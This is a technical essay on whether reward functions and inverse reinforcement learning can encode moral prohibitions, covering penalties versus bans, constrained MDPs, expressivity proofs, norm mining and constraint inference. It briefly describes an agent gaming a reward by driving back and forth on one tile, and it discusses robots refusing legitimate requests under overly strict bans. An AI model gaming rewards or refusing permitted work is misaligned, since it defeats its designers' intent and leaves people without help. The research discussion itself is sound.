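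Removing theft from the available actions at every step does block the trade. The simplest norms that Arnold and colleagues describe work this way. In one of their examples, a robot in a grid of nine squares can finish at either of two goals. A norm forbids the goal in the upper-left square, which is easier to reach and may have the higher reward. The robot learns the best route to the other goal without ever comparing the forbidden square with anything.

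Anthropic made a similar distinction in its January 2026 constitution for its Claude models. Claude is meant to weigh most considerations against each other, but a short list of hard constraints, such as never helping anyone build weapons capable of mass casualties, applies whatever the other considerations are. The constitution describes these constraints as limits on Claude's own actions, not as goals for it to promote. Claude must never assist a bioweapons attack, but it has no duty to stop one by any means available. It should also keep a hard constraint today even if it predicts that doing so will lead to retraining that makes it break one later, a situation close to the cable example. The constraints can't conflict, because refusing to act satisfies all of them.

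### When a penalty is as good as a ban

In a single environment that the designer knows completely, a finite penalty can usually reproduce a ban. In the shop with $p = 0.05$, stealing a trinket worth 60 gains the robot at most 55 over its best lawful alternative, so an inner penalty of 56 is enough to prevent the theft, whatever the trinket's price. In the grid, the penalty on the forbidden square only has to exceed what the robot gains by finishing there. More generally, if every step earns between 0 and $M$, no policy can earn more than $M/(1-\gamma)$ in total. A penalty above that figure makes a violation worse than any lawful option, as long as a lawful option always exists. With $M = 10$ and $\gamma = 0.9$, the figure is 100.

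The penalty needed to prevent theft depends on the environment, not on the norm, although a large enough penalty arguably covers most engineering problems. If the shop starts selling rings worth 500, a penalty of 56 no longer deters theft. If the robot learns to plan further ahead, with $\gamma = 0.99$, the safe penalty rises from 100 to 1,000. The learner can't infer from the customers' behavior how much to add, because their norm against theft didn't change when the rings arrived.

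Constrained MDPs avoid the problem by keeping the two things separate. *Shortest-Path Constrained Reinforcement Learning for Sparse Reward Tasks* (2021) gives the usual definition. Alongside the reward there is a cost for each step, and a policy is only allowed if its expected discounted cost,

$$C(\pi) = E\left[\sum_t \gamma^t c(s_t, a_t)\right]$$

stays at or below a threshold. Among the allowed policies, the agent looks for the one with the highest reward. The threshold doesn't have to change when the rewards do.

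Suppose a hospital porter can deliver parcels by a shortcut through a crowded corridor or by a longer route. The shortcut is worth 10 to him, but he knocks into somebody half the time. The longer route is worth 4 and harms nobody. The hospital caps expected harm at 0.2 per delivery. Always taking the shortcut would exceed the cap, so the best policy is to take it at random 40% of the time. This uses the whole allowance, since $0.4 \times 0.5 = 0.2$, and has an expected value of $0.4 \times 10 + 0.6 \times 4 = 6.4$.

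With one reward function that has a penalty of $w$ per collision, no value of $w$ makes the 40% policy the only best one. The shortcut is worth $10 - 0.5w$ and the long way 4, so the porter should always take the shortcut if $w$ is below 12 and never take it if $w$ is above 12. If $w$ is exactly 12, the two routes are equal and every mixture is optimal, including taking the shortcut every time.

*ReLOAD* (2023) calls the attempt to fold constraints into one reward the scalarization fallacy. Even with the ideal weight for each constraint, the combined reward can produce the wrong behavior, because an ordinary MDP always has an optimal policy that doesn't randomize and a constrained one may not. Randomizing is needed in only a few states. *Reinforcement Learning* (2015), a set of notes on algorithms for MDPs, gives a fixed limit on their number, which in the standard theory is the number of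 constraints.

*ReLOAD* also points out an exception, that a single reward does nearly as well when the threshold is close to the lowest or highest possible value. If the hospital lowers its cap to zero, the porter should always go the long way round, and any $w$ above 12 produces that behavior. A total ban is thus easier to express as a reward than a partial limit. The formal results about constrained MDPs therefore support the critics more on norms that work like a budget, such as acceptable levels of risk or noise, than on the taboos the critics had in mind.

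A learner can also go wrong by mistaking a cap on an action for a mild dislike of it. Suppose it sees porters who keep to a cap take the shortcut 40% of the time and assumes, as before, that they choose better actions more often, with $\lambda = 10$. It will infer that the shortcut is worse by $10 \times \ln(0.6/0.4)$, or about 4. In a larger hospital, the shortcut saves more time and is worth 10 more, but the porters' cap still allows it only 40% of the time. The learner now rates the shortcut as better by 6, takes it 64% of the time, and causes an expected harm of 0.32 per delivery.

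### What a single reward can rank

In 2016, David Abel and Michael Littman co-authored a proposal to use reinforcement learning as a framework for ethics. They later co-authored *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* (Abel, Dabney, et al., 2021), which examines what rewards can't express. In the paper, a designer, Alice, knows which behavior she wants and has to get it from a learner, Bob, who maximizes reward. Alice may specify a set of acceptable policies, a ranking of policies, or a ranking of trajectories, but the reward may depend only on the current step. The paper proves that each of these three kinds of task includes cases that no such reward can express.

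Their simplest case has two states and two actions, and the task is to choose each action in exactly one state. The moral counterpart is a norm of equal treatment. A regular customer and a stranger come to the till, and the robot may give a discount to both or to neither, but not to only one. Let $x$ be the reward for giving the regular a discount and $y$ the reward for giving the stranger one. Treating them alike earns $x + y$ or 0, and favoring one of them earns $x$ or $y$. For "neither" to beat favoritism, $x$ and $y$ must both be negative. But then giving both a discount earns less than giving it to only one. So no reward function works unless the state records what the robot did for the earlier customer.

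Abel and colleagues tested whether such cases are rare by drawing 200 random sets of acceptable policies for each of many settings, mostly with four states and three actions. In nearly every setting, some of the sets had no matching reward, and the share without one grew as the acceptable policies became less alike. Their algorithm efficiently finds a suitable reward whenever one exists and reports when none does. They used it to build a reward for two extremely cautious policies in a small grid with a fire, where the agent slips sideways 35% of the time. An agent trained on that reward learned to behave as intended, while the usual reward, with 1 for the goal and −1 for the fire, produced slightly different behavior. But the algorithm needs the list of acceptable policies as input, so it carries out Dreier's recipe and has the same difficulty. It also needs the environment as input, and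 Abel and colleagues prove that a task can have a suitable reward in each of several environments without any one reward that works in all of them.

A ban alone is easy to express as a reward. If theft has a reward of −1 and everything else has 0, the optimal policies are exactly those that never steal. The difficulty begins when the agent also wants a trinket. Skalse and Abate study agents with several rewards and ask when one reward can reproduce the agent's whole ranking of policies, not only its favorite. They think the whole ranking matters because a learner in a complex environment rarely finds the best policy, so the reward must also order the imperfect ones correctly. They find that one reward can do this only if the agent's ranking follows a weighted sum of its separate rewards. They compare this to a 1955 theorem by the economist John Harsanyi, which shows that under certain conditions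 a group's preferences must be a weighted sum of its members' utilities. Except in degenerate cases, one reward cannot reproduce a strict order of priority, in which the robot considers money only when two policies involve equal amounts of theft, or a rule that one reward must reach a threshold before the next one counts.

Skalse and Abate also discuss norms about what could happen. A shop assistant can break the rule "Don't leave the till where a customer could reach into it" even on a day when nobody touches the till. They prove that some ordinary reward will match such a rule in any one known environment, but that no reward will match it in every environment unless the rule didn't really depend on possibilities. To write the reward for a known environment, somebody would have to list every state in which a customer could reach the money.

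Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2022) prove in *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* that a reward for the current step is enough to express an agent's preferences if and only if those preferences satisfy five axioms. Four are the standard axioms of expected utility theory, and the fifth removes the need to remember earlier events. Prohibitions conflict most directly with continuity, one of the standard four. Suppose a customer would rather buy the trinket than go home without it, and would rather go home without it than steal it. Continuity requires that some gamble between buying and stealing be exactly as good to her as going home without it. If she has an absolute ban on stealing, there is no such gamble, because she won't accept any chance of stealing in exchange for a better chance of buying.

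Caps violate a different axiom, independence, under which mixing two options with the same third possibility shouldn't reverse a preference between them. The hospital's cap rules out the shortcut as a regular practice, since its expected harm is 0.5. But if there is a 60% chance that someone will cancel the delivery anyway, planning to take the shortcut has an expected harm of only 0.2, which the cap allows, and is worth more than planning to go the long way. Under the cap, the porter should therefore take the shortcut because he might not have had to go at all. This is hard to defend and suggests that the axioms are sometimes right and the constraint wrong, though refusing to gamble on theft seems much easier to defend.

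In *The syntax and semantics of goals*, Abel and Ho (2026) treat reward as a notation whose meaning is a preference between ways of behaving. On this view, a theft penalty of 26 does not measure how wrong theft is. The penalty has meaning only through the behaviors it ranks above others, and that ranking changes with the shop.

### The cost of a strict ban

A learner could err on the side of safety and set the inner cost at a million, since any value above 25 is consistent with the behavior of a customer who pays. But robots make mistakes. Suppose there is a 1 in 10,000 chance that the till fails to register a payment, so that the robot leaves with something unpaid. With an inner cost of a million, each trip has an expected penalty of 100, while the trinket is worth only 30 after paying for it. The robot therefore stays at home, as it would whenever the chance of an error is above about 3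 in 100,000. An infinite penalty would keep it at home if there were any risk at all, and no shop can eliminate that risk.

One reply is that the norm forbids knowingly leaving without paying, so a faulty till doesn't make anyone a thief. That is probably how most people understand theft. But it doesn't settle what the robot may do when it is fairly sure, though not certain, that its payment failed. The ban could apply only above some probability of theft, say 1%. Frank Jackson and Michael Smith showed in *Absolutist Moral Theories and Uncertainty* (2006) that such thresholds give inconsistent advice. Two trips with a 0.8% chance of theft are each permissible, but a plan to make both is forbidden because it has a 1.6% chance of at least one theft. Anthropic's constitution uses roughly this kind of threshold. Its hard constraints apply only in flagrant cases, where Claude knows it would be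 doing the forbidden thing or thinks it quite likely, and it leaves other cases to judgment.

A ban can also be wrong. Brennan and colleagues model this by treating a ban as a belief so strong that no experience can change it. In their model, an agent starts out as if it had already seen people reward the forbidden act $\alpha$ times and the rule $\beta$ times. If people then never reward the act, the probability that the agent commits it after $n$ further experiences is

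$$\frac{\alpha}{\alpha + \beta + n}$$

With $\alpha = \beta = 1$, this is 1/2 at the start, 1/10 after 8 experiences and 1/100 after 98, and it never reaches zero. A larger $\beta$ makes violations rarer from the start, and an infinite $\beta$ rules them out. Brennan and colleagues compare the cases over 139 experiences of the same situation, with $\alpha = 1$ throughout. They assume that any copy of the agent that does the wrong thing is removed and that the operator refills the group from the survivors.

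| Starting belief | Expected violations if people never reward the act | Chance that a group of 100 copies survives if people reward the act 5% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| $\beta = 1$ | 4.5 | 0.92 |
| $\beta = 100$ | 0.87 | 0.31 |
| $\beta = 10{,}000$ | 0.014 | 0.001 |
| $\beta = \infty$ (a ban) | 0 | 0.001 |

Strong beliefs are good if the designer is right and nearly as bad as a ban if the designer is wrong. The last column depends heavily on the assumption that refusing a legitimate request is fatal. A shop robot that wrongly refuses 5% of requests would annoy its owner, but she would probably correct it rather than scrap it.

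Later training also can't wear away a ban. Without a ban, an agent in the model that starts with $\beta = 1$ and follows a rule through 100 experiences will again be as likely as not to break it after another 100 experiences in an environment that rewards only the task. Its first violation will probably come within the first 12 of these. This matters for systems that go through many rounds of training for different purposes.

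Brennan and colleagues also consider a compromise for cases where refusing a rewarded act is disadvantageous but not fatal. The agent estimates how often people approve of the act and treats it as strictly forbidden until the estimate rises above a threshold, and only then reconsiders. I find this closer than either a penalty or a permanent ban to how people hold most of their prohibitions. They don't reconsider whether to steal each time they see something expensive, but they can come to think that a rule was a mistake. The estimate still depends on what people reward, so a robot that worked among thieves for long enough would come to permit theft.

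### Reward terms that people designed

The best recent evidence for the reward side comes from a driving game in *Learning social norms enhances compatibility in dynamic human–AI coordination* (Yang, Liu and colleagues, 2026). In the game, 96 people played a pedestrian and a driver who both want to cross an intersection first. Players lose points for changing speed and earn 50 for crossing first. A collision erases both players' scores and deducts a further 100 points from the driver and 150 from the pedestrian. The researchers compared good and bad rounds among 3,456 games and identified three norms of successful play: the outcome should become predictable early, one player should yield when the other claims priority, and whoever has the advantage should usually go first.

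They put these norms into the prompts of language models, which then coordinated better with people. They also trained two agents by reinforcement learning, one on the game's score alone and one on the score plus reward terms for predictability, complementary behavior and the two players' joint welfare. The estimated collision probability settled at about 0.15 for the agent trained on the score alone and about 0.05 for the other. In a tournament of ten policies, the agent with the extra terms had the highest individual and joint scores, followed closely by a policy copied from a language model with the norms in its prompt.

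Reward terms can express norms about as well as written instructions can, at least here, which is evidence against blaming the reward format itself. But these norms come in degrees, like Arnold and colleagues' aspirations, and the agents trained and competed in the same game. The norm closest to a prohibition was avoiding collisions, and a collision probability of 0.05 would be far too high for a ban on hitting pedestrians.

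Yang and colleagues also didn't infer the reward by IRL. They worked out the norms themselves, wrote a term for each quantity they wanted to encourage, and tuned the weights by trial on a sample of the human data. The agents they trained only to imitate human players all did worse than the agents that had the norms. The agent that imitated only the best games did worse than those that imitated both good and bad games. Yang and colleagues think this is because it had never seen anyone recover from a failure to coordinate.

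## What people refrain from doing is missing from the record

A robot that learns only from honest customers is in a similar position to the agent that imitated only the best games, because a month of the customers' behavior may not include a single theft.

Arnold and colleagues argue that this gap is to be expected, since norms exist partly to spare people from trying the forbidden act. Letting a machine learn by trial and error that it shouldn't stab people would be too dangerous. A machine can avoid that danger by only watching people, but then it can't choose what it sees. If the people it watches follow the norm, it may never learn what to do in the situations the norm is supposed to prevent.

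Sometimes the record includes the situation and lacks only the forbidden act, as when a customer stands near the door with a trinket they haven't paid for and then goes to the till. In other cases the whole situation is missing. No customer has ever held a knife to the cashier's throat, so the records contain nothing about what a customer who did so should do next.

In both cases, IRL can only put upper limits on the missing rewards, and these limits give no guidance to a robot that gets into a forbidden situation by mistake.

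### Three silences

Suppose three people leave a shop without stealing anything. One saw an umbrella she had no use for and left it there. Another wanted a trinket, noticed that nobody was watching the door, and thought about walking out with it, but paid for it. The third also wanted a trinket and paid, but never thought of stealing it. The records contain no theft by any of them, and the two who bought trinkets have identical trajectories.

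A customer leaving someone else's umbrella on its hook is not evidence of a norm against stealing if the customer would have left it there even in a town where everyone stole.

The customer who considered stealing but paid fits the assumptions of IRL. She compared two options and chose one, so we can infer from her payment that something about stealing outweighed the gain.

The customer who never thought of stealing didn't compare it with paying. She may have absorbed the norm so thoroughly that theft isn't an option for her. Or she may lack imagination, and would walk out with the trinket if a friend pointed out the unwatched door. A learner that assumes she considered every option will misread her. Suppose 10,000 such customers pay and nobody steals. If the learner uses $\lambda = 10$ as before and takes theft to be rarer than 1 in 10,000, it will infer that paying is better than stealing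 by more than $10 \times \ln 10{,}000$, or about 92. Yet for a customer who would steal after a hint from a friend, stealing could be the better option.

### Options that never come to mind

Psychologists have found some evidence that people don't consider immoral options. *Morality Constrains the Default Representation of What Is Possible* (Phillips and Cushman, 2017) compares people's immediate judgments of what is possible with their judgments after reflection.

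In *By default, people treat immoral actions as impossible* (Phillips, 2017), participants read short stories about people with a problem, such as a driver whose car breaks down on the way to the airport, and judged what the person could possibly do about it. The 144 options included ordinary ones such as taking a taxi, physically impossible ones such as levitating, irrational ones such as selling the car in exchange for a ride, and immoral ones such as hijacking the next car. Half the participants had 1.5 seconds to answer, and the other half had unlimited time. Both groups agreed that the ordinary acts were possible. Participants with unlimited time rarely called the immoral or irrational acts impossible, but those with 1.5 seconds did so almost 40% of the time.

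Cushman told the Harvard Gazette (2017) that this is a practical way to think. People shouldn't do immoral or irrational things anyway, so they can call them impossible and concentrate on options that deserve their time.

Watkins and Brandt (2019), in *The moral landscape of war*, replicated the effect in a registered report, where a journal reviews the study's plan before anyone knows the results. For acts such as killing a person or torturing a child, the effect depended on how immoral the act was. A war setting, where killing enemy combatants is permissible, didn't change what people rule out in the way Watkins and Brandt had predicted. This may mean that the habit of ruling out immoral acts is too crude to follow the norms of a particular setting.

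Children seem to have the habit too. *Moral judgments reflect default representations of possibility*, a later paper from Phillips's lab, cites studies in which children aged three to five judged that stealing was impossible and would take magic, to about the same extent as breaking a physical law.

Participants in the adult studies read each act on a screen, so the studies measure how readily people dismiss an option presented to them. Participants still accepted the immoral and irrational acts as possible in most of their hurried answers. The studies don't test whether hijacking a car would have occurred to participants unprompted. *How we know what not to think* (Phillips, Morris and Cushman, 2019) reviewed research across the cognitive sciences and concluded that people by default consider actions that are both likely and generally valuable.

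If that is right, many things besides immoral acts never come to mind. In one story from *Moral judgments reflect default representations of possibility*, Emily has baked a cake for her son's class and realizes just before serving it that it contains nuts, which one child is allergic to. She could lie and say it is nut-free, which is immoral. She could postpone the party for a month, which is irrational, or find a nut-free cake in the house, which is improbable. A record of what parents do in her situation would probably contain none of these, though only the lie breaks a moral norm.

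A robot that plans with an MDP doesn't have this filter, because it evaluates every available action. People may stay honest partly because they ignore bad options, but the robot would have only its reward function to keep it honest. A learner that correctly models people as ignoring bad options will conclude that the records contain no information about the reward for hijacking a car, so nothing it learns will deter a robot that is late for a flight from hijacking one. A learner that wrongly assumes everyone considered hijacking and rejected it will give it a low reward, and its robot will behave better because of the mistake. The same mistake will make the robot equally averse to selling its own car for a ride.

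### Learning from examples of compliance

Children learning to speak face a similar problem. They hear mostly correct sentences, and people seldom tell them which sentences would be wrong. In *Language Identification in the Limit* (1967), E. Mark Gold studied a learner that hears only correct sentences. It hears them one at a time, with every sentence of the language appearing eventually, and guesses the language after each one. It succeeds if its guesses eventually settle permanently on the right language. Gold proved that no learner can succeed with every language in a family that contains all the finite languages and at least one infinite one.

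To see why, suppose a learner can identify every finite language and a teacher tries to teach it an infinite one. The teacher repeats one sentence until the learner guesses the language that contains only that sentence, as it eventually must. The teacher then adds a second sentence and repeats both until the learner guesses the language that contains just those two, and so on. Every sentence of the infinite language eventually appears, but the learner never stops changing its guess.

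For norms, the language is the set of trajectories that the norms allow, and each compliant customer's trajectory is one sentence. A learner that starts by assuming everything is allowed will never see a trajectory that contradicts this assumption, because everything compliant customers do would also be allowed if there were no norms. A learner that allows only what it has already seen will forbid customers to buy two trinkets until somebody does it. It will also forbid them to put a trinket back on the shelf, which the norms allow, if nobody does so while the robot is watching.

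The critics' remedy has the same difficulty. Arnold and colleagues suggest that a machine could learn norms by grammatical inference, which reconstructs a finite automaton, a simple model with a fixed number of states, from sequences that the automaton accepts and, they add in parentheses, ones it rejects. The rejected sequences matter because finite automata can describe every finite language and many infinite ones. Gold's theorem therefore applies to any learner that sees only accepted sequences, whether it learns a reward or a logical formula.

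The theorem is about the worst case, though. Gold's learner has to cope with sentences in any order, even one chosen to mislead it, and doesn't know how often each sentence should appear. James Horning showed in 1969 that a learner can identify certain kinds of grammars from correct sentences alone if the sentences are drawn at random from a grammar with fixed probabilities. A missing sentence is then evidence against any grammar under which it should have appeared by now.

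*Moral judgments reflect default representations of possibility* cites a 2016 study by Roberts, Gelman and Ho in which children inferred what people ought to do just from learning what people normally do. This is an efficient way to learn norms, but it may also lead children to mistake common habits for norms.

### When absence counts as evidence

How much a missing act proves depends on how often it would have happened without the norm. Let $q$ be the probability that a customer who has the opportunity to steal, and no norm against it, does so. If the records are independent, the chance that $N$ of them contain no theft even though there is no norm is

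$$(1-q)^N$$

| Chance $q$ of the act without the norm | Chance of not seeing it in 10 records | Records needed to bring that chance down to 0.05 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.001 | 5 |
| 0.12 | 0.28 | 24 |
| 0.01 | 0.90 | about 300 |
| 0.0001 | 0.999 | about 30,000 |

The figure of 0.12 comes from the shop that catches half its thieves. Buying the trinket there is worth 30 and stealing it is worth 10, so a customer without scruples and with $\lambda = 10$ steals about 12% of the time. In the shop where $p$ is 0.2, stealing is worth 40 and the same customer steals about 73% of the time. Three paying customers in that shop are therefore stronger evidence of a norm than 20 in the shop that catches half its thieves.

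Suppose a learner initially gives a norm against some act a 50% chance of existing and assumes that people would never break it. If each record would have a probability $q$ of 0.01 of containing the act without the norm, ten records without the act should raise the learner's confidence in the norm only to 53%. After 300 such records, its confidence should be about 95%.

The number of records a learner needs to detect a norm depends on how tempting the forbidden act is, not on how serious it would be. Hardly anyone would poison a shop's free coffee even if no norm forbade it, because few people have any reason to, but people are tempted to push in at the till every day. A learner would therefore find the norm against pushing in long before it found any sign of a norm against poisoning.

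The calculation also assumes that the records are independent. If the 300 records come from ten regular customers who each decided long ago whether they are people who steal, there are effectively ten records. A learner also has to consider many possible prohibitions at once. Suppose there are 1,000 acts that no norm forbids, each with a $q$ of 0.01. After 300 records, about 50 of them will not have happened yet, and the learner will wrongly conclude that all 50 are prohibited. It takes nearly 1,000 records to reduce the expected number of such mistakes to 0.05.

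The hardest part is estimating $q$, the chance that someone without the norm would steal the trinket. If everyone in the records has the norm, the learner has to estimate $q$ from other information, such as how much customers value the trinket and how often the shop catches thieves. Constraint inference works this way. A learner that sets $q$ at 0.5 when it is really 0.01 will treat ten records without a theft as nearly conclusive evidence of the norm, even though they are very weak evidence.

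Acts that never come to mind complicate the estimate. Suppose nine customers in ten never think of stealing in the shop where $p$ is 0.2. If they wouldn't think of it without the norm either, $q$ falls from 0.73 to about 0.07, and the learner needs 40 records instead of three. If the norm keeps them from thinking of it, $q$ stays at 0.73, because people without the norm would think of it. So the learner has to know why customers don't think of stealing, which it can't infer from their purchases.

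### Norm mining without enforcement

Researchers who study multi-agent systems call the search for norms in data "norm mining." *What if Pinocchio Were a Reinforcement Learning Agent* (Alcaraz, 2026), a doctoral thesis, reviews about 15 years of this work. Among other things, it examines whether each method can detect prohibitions without seeing anyone punish a breach.

Some of the methods learn by trial and error. Alcaraz describes them as typically efficient, but they break norms several times before they identify the right behavior, and Arnold and colleagues think norms exist to prevent that kind of trial. Other methods ask agents who already know the norms, which is fairly safe but the hardest to implement well. Observing is also safe, but Alcaraz says it may struggle with prohibitions, particularly when every observed agent complies and there are no violations to detect. Alcaraz is sympathetic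 to norm mining but reports the same difficulty that critics of IRL raise.

Even so, the review credits many methods with detecting prohibitions without enforcement. Mahmoud and colleagues treat infrequent patterns of behavior as possible signs of avoidance, and in other papers they look for steps missing from an expected sequence. Savarimuthu and colleagues mine event sequences for rules, and Dam and colleagues search the records of open-source software projects for breaches of coding conventions. Methods for analyzing contracts and laws look for prohibitions in the wording, so they don't need data on behavior.

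But learning norms without observing punishment is easier than learning them without observing breaches. An act has to happen occasionally for anyone to notice that it is rare, and a project in which everyone followed the coding conventions would contain no breaches to find. Of the behavioral signals in the review, only missing steps and avoided options could reveal a norm in a community where everyone complies.

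There is also little evidence from real communities. According to *Mining International Political Norms from the GDELT Database* (2020), most work on norm learning is limited to simulated societies, such as a park where agents litter. That paper instead looks for norms in a large database of events between countries. Alcaraz reports that a model combining norms with probabilities explained the events better than one using probabilities alone.

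The clearest attempt to learn norms from agents who always comply is *Norm Identification through Plan Recognition* (Oren and Meneguzzi, 2020). Its observer knows every plan the agents could use. When it sees an agent travel from Aberdeen to Paris, it infers the agent's goal and works out the other possible routes. It then lists every place on those routes that the agent didn't pass through as possibly prohibited for that trip. If another traveler later passes through one of these places, the observer removes it from the list. If travelers always avoid London, it stays on the list.

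Oren and Meneguzzi extended the method to agents who sometimes break norms. Their version counts how often each possible prohibition seems to hold and how often it seems not to. It accepts any prohibition with no evidence against it, even if there is no evidence for it either. This amounts to assuming that $q$ is close to 1 for every alternative. If travelers without any norm would go through London on only 1% of trips, the observer will probably list London as forbidden after ten trips, whether or not there is a norm against it.

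They acknowledge part of this problem. Travelers may avoid a route because it costs more, and a place that people can only reach through forbidden places will look forbidden too. They report that an earlier version of the method found the forbidden and required places and maneuvers in a simulated road network where every driver complied. That version ignored the context of each norm, and they left a detailed evaluation of the published method to future work.

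### How far "no trace" is true

Arnold and colleagues are right that if everyone complies with a norm, the forbidden act is missing from the record. But the norm can still affect what people do instead. If customers pay for a trinket when they could walk out with it unseen, a few such purchases can be good evidence that something keeps them from stealing, as long as the learner knows how much they want the trinket. The purchases don't help the learner tell whether that something is conscience or a distaste for stealing. For an act like poisoning the coffee, the norm's effect on behavior is so small that no shop could collect enough records to detect it.

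Some norms apply only after another norm has been broken. For example, someone who has stolen a trinket should return it, and perhaps apologize or pay for any damage. Oren and Meneguzzi call these norms contrary-to-duty obligations, and their method doesn't cover them. If nobody steals, these norms never apply, however long the robot watches, so $N$ is zero and the chance of seeing nothing is 1, whatever $q$ is.

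Exceptions to a norm can also be missing from the record. If the shop never catches fire, the robot won't learn that it may take the fire extinguisher without paying in a fire, no matter how many customers it watches pay.

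## Inferring forbidden acts from tempting options not taken

Constraint inference compares what people do with what they would do if they cared only about their goal, and uses the difference to estimate which acts are forbidden. Suppose ten people walk from a station to an office. They can cross a private garden, which takes 1 unit of time and effort, or go around by the road, which takes 3. All ten go around.

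The learner assumes that people choose each route with a probability proportional to $e^{-\text{cost}}$, so they usually take the cheaper one. If nothing kept them out of the garden, each of them would cross it with probability

$$\frac{e^{-1}}{e^{-1} + e^{-3}} \approx 0.88$$

and go around with probability 0.12. The chance that all ten would go around is $0.12^{10}$, or about 6 in 10 billion. This is the $(1-q)^N$ calculation from the shop, with $q$ now worked out from the costs. If the garden is off limits, everyone has to go around and the chance is 1. The ban makes the record more than a billion times as probable, so the learner should infer that something keeps people out.

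Now suppose the garden is a bog, and crossing it lowers reward by 10. All ten would go around with probability 0.99 even if they were free to cross, so the record is hardly any evidence of a ban.

The strength of the evidence also depends on how reliably people choose the easier route. Here $\lambda$, defined as in the shop example, is 1. If it were 10, people under no ban would cross the easy garden only 55% of the time, and the record would be about 2,900 times as probable with the ban as without it, instead of more than a billion times.

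### Adding one ban at a time

Chou, Berenson and Ozay (2018), in *Learning Constraints from Demonstrations*, also inferred what is forbidden from options the demonstrator passed up. Their method generates trajectories that would have served her objective better than the one she chose, treats them as unsafe, and looks for a set of forbidden states that fits both these and the safe trajectories she demonstrated. Several sets may fit, and Scobee and Sastry (2019), in *Maximum Likelihood Constraint Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, proposed ranking them by how probable each one makes the demonstrations.

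They start with an MDP that includes the goal, such as getting somewhere quickly, but none of the bans. Each possible trajectory $\xi$ has probability $e^{R(\xi)}/Z$, where $R(\xi)$ is its total reward and $Z$ is the sum of $e^{R(\xi)}$ over all possible trajectories. A ban $C$ removes some trajectories from the sum, which reduces it to $Z(C)$ and makes every remaining trajectory more probable. The probability of a set $D$ of $N$ independent demonstrations is then

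$$P(D \mid C) = \frac{1}{Z(C)^N} \prod_{\xi \in D} e^{R(\xi)}$$

if none of them breaks the ban, and zero if any of them does. The product is the same for every ban that the demonstrators respect, so the best ban is the one with the smallest $Z(C)$. It removes the trajectories that people would most probably have taken, without removing any that they did take. In the garden example, the ban reduces $Z$ from 0.418 to 0.050.

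Taken literally, this rule would forbid everything that nobody did, because each added ban reduces $Z$ further. Scobee and Sastry avoid this by considering only small bans, each covering one state, one action or one feature. Their algorithm adds the ban that removes the most probability, recalculates what people would do under it, and repeats. It stops when the next ban would improve the match between predicted and observed behavior by less than a set threshold.

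In tests on a simulated grid of 81 squares, where agents try to take the shortest path from one corner to another, the algorithm used 100 demonstrations and correctly found a forbidden feature, then a forbidden action, then forbidden squares. It missed a ban on moving diagonally up and to the left, because that move leads away from the goal and agents would rarely make it even if it were allowed. With fewer than ten demonstrations and a very low threshold, it matched the behavior closely but inferred many bans that didn't exist.

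The second test used recordings of 16 volunteers walking around an obstacle on the floor. To find out what the volunteers wanted, Scobee and Sastry first applied ordinary IRL to recordings of people crossing the same space without the obstacle. Their algorithm then inferred from the volunteers' paths that there was an obstacle in the middle of the space. It missed some of the squares the obstacle covered and marked three that were free.

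Comparing behavior before and after a ban is a good way to distinguish the ban's effects from people's goals, but it is seldom possible for moral norms. For example, a town that bans smoking in cafés could compare recordings from before and after, but nobody has recordings of shoppers from before there was a norm against theft.

The method also requires every demonstrator to comply. If one customer among thousands steals, the ban on theft gets a probability of zero and the algorithm will never propose it, even though a norm can still exist when a few people break it.

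It is also hard to tell which part of an avoided route is forbidden. Suppose the route through a garden goes through a gate, over a lawn and past a flowerbed, and no other route includes any of these. Banning any one of them rules out the same trajectories, so the demonstrations are equally probable under all three bans. A robot that infers a ban on the gate alone would then treat other lawns as permitted, even if the demonstrators were avoiding the lawn.

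### Learning bans with neural networks

*Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Anwar, Malik and colleagues, 2020) extended the method to settings with too many states to check one at a time. In its introductory example, an agent can reach its goal over either of two bridges, and the lower one is on the shorter route. In the real world a lion sits on the lower bridge, but the simulator in which the agent trains doesn't include the lion. An expert who knows about the lion takes the upper bridge, and the learner infers that it should avoid the lower one.

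Their learner uses a neural network to give each state-action pair a number between 0 and 1, where 1 means allowed. Training alternates between two steps. The learner first trains a policy to get as much goal reward as possible while avoiding whatever the network currently marks as forbidden. It then compares this policy's trajectories with the expert's and lowers the numbers for things the policy does and the expert doesn't. An extra term pushes all the numbers toward 1, so the network forbids as little as possible.

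In one test, agents earn 3 points whenever they drive onto a golden tile on a track. An agent that maximizes points moves back and forth on one tile and earns more than the expert, who drives around the track as the designer intended. The other two tests use simulated robots, a two-legged "cheetah" and a four-legged "ant", that earn reward for covering distance. Both move backward more easily than forward, but the researchers forbade them to go more than 3 units behind the starting point. The method reached the expert's performance in all three tests, as did a baseline adapted from imitation learning that adds the learned term directly to the reward.

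The two methods performed differently when the researchers transferred the bans learned from the ant to a different robot, which earns reward for moving in a circle, and to an ant with two disabled legs. Only the robots with the new method's ban performed as well as an expert. Those with the baseline's ban never broke the rule, but they earned less reward than robots that ignored it. Anwar and colleagues think the baseline had forbidden too much.

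The lion example also shows that learning a ban is different from learning a norm. The expert avoids the bridge because it is dangerous, and the walkers avoid the garden because it belongs to someone else, but the learner makes the same inference about both. The expert can use the bridge again once the lion leaves, but walkers still aren't entitled to cross the garden when its owner goes on holiday. A robot that has learned only "avoid this place" can't tell which of these changes makes it acceptable to enter.

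### When the learner doesn't know the goal

All these methods rely on knowing what people want. Anwar and colleagues defend this assumption by arguing that most tasks have the form "do this without doing those other things," and that the first part is usually easy to write down. That is plausible for a robot that has to cover distance, but less so for a customer, whose goals may include saving money, impressing a friend and supporting a local business.

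A learner that has to infer both the costs and the ban from the same ten walks can't tell whether the garden is easy to cross but forbidden, or boggy but allowed. The probability of the observed walks is 1 in the first case and 0.99 in the second.

A learner that knows the garden is easy to cross still can't tell a ban from a large penalty. Suppose guilt about trespassing lowers the reward for crossing by 9, so that people cross about once in 1,100 trips. The learner would still have about a 5% chance of seeing no crossings in 3,300 trips. If the penalty were 20, people would cross about once in 66 million trips. However many trips without a crossing the learner sees, some larger penalty would fit the data almost as well as a ban.

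The two groups behave differently when circumstances change. If a flood raises the cost of the road to 30, people with a penalty of 9 will nearly always cross the garden, while people who treat crossing as forbidden will not.

### Constraint inference as ordinary IRL

If a ban and a penalty fit the same data, a learner might as well look for the penalty. Hugessen, Wiltzer and Berseth (2024), in *Simplifying Constraint Inference with Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, prove a version of this. They start from the usual way of stating constraint inference as a search over a cost function $c$, a weight $w$ on that cost, and a policy $\pi$:

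$$\max_{c}\ \max_{w > 0}\ \min_{\pi}\ \left[ J(\pi_E, r - wc) - J(\pi, r - wc) \right]$$

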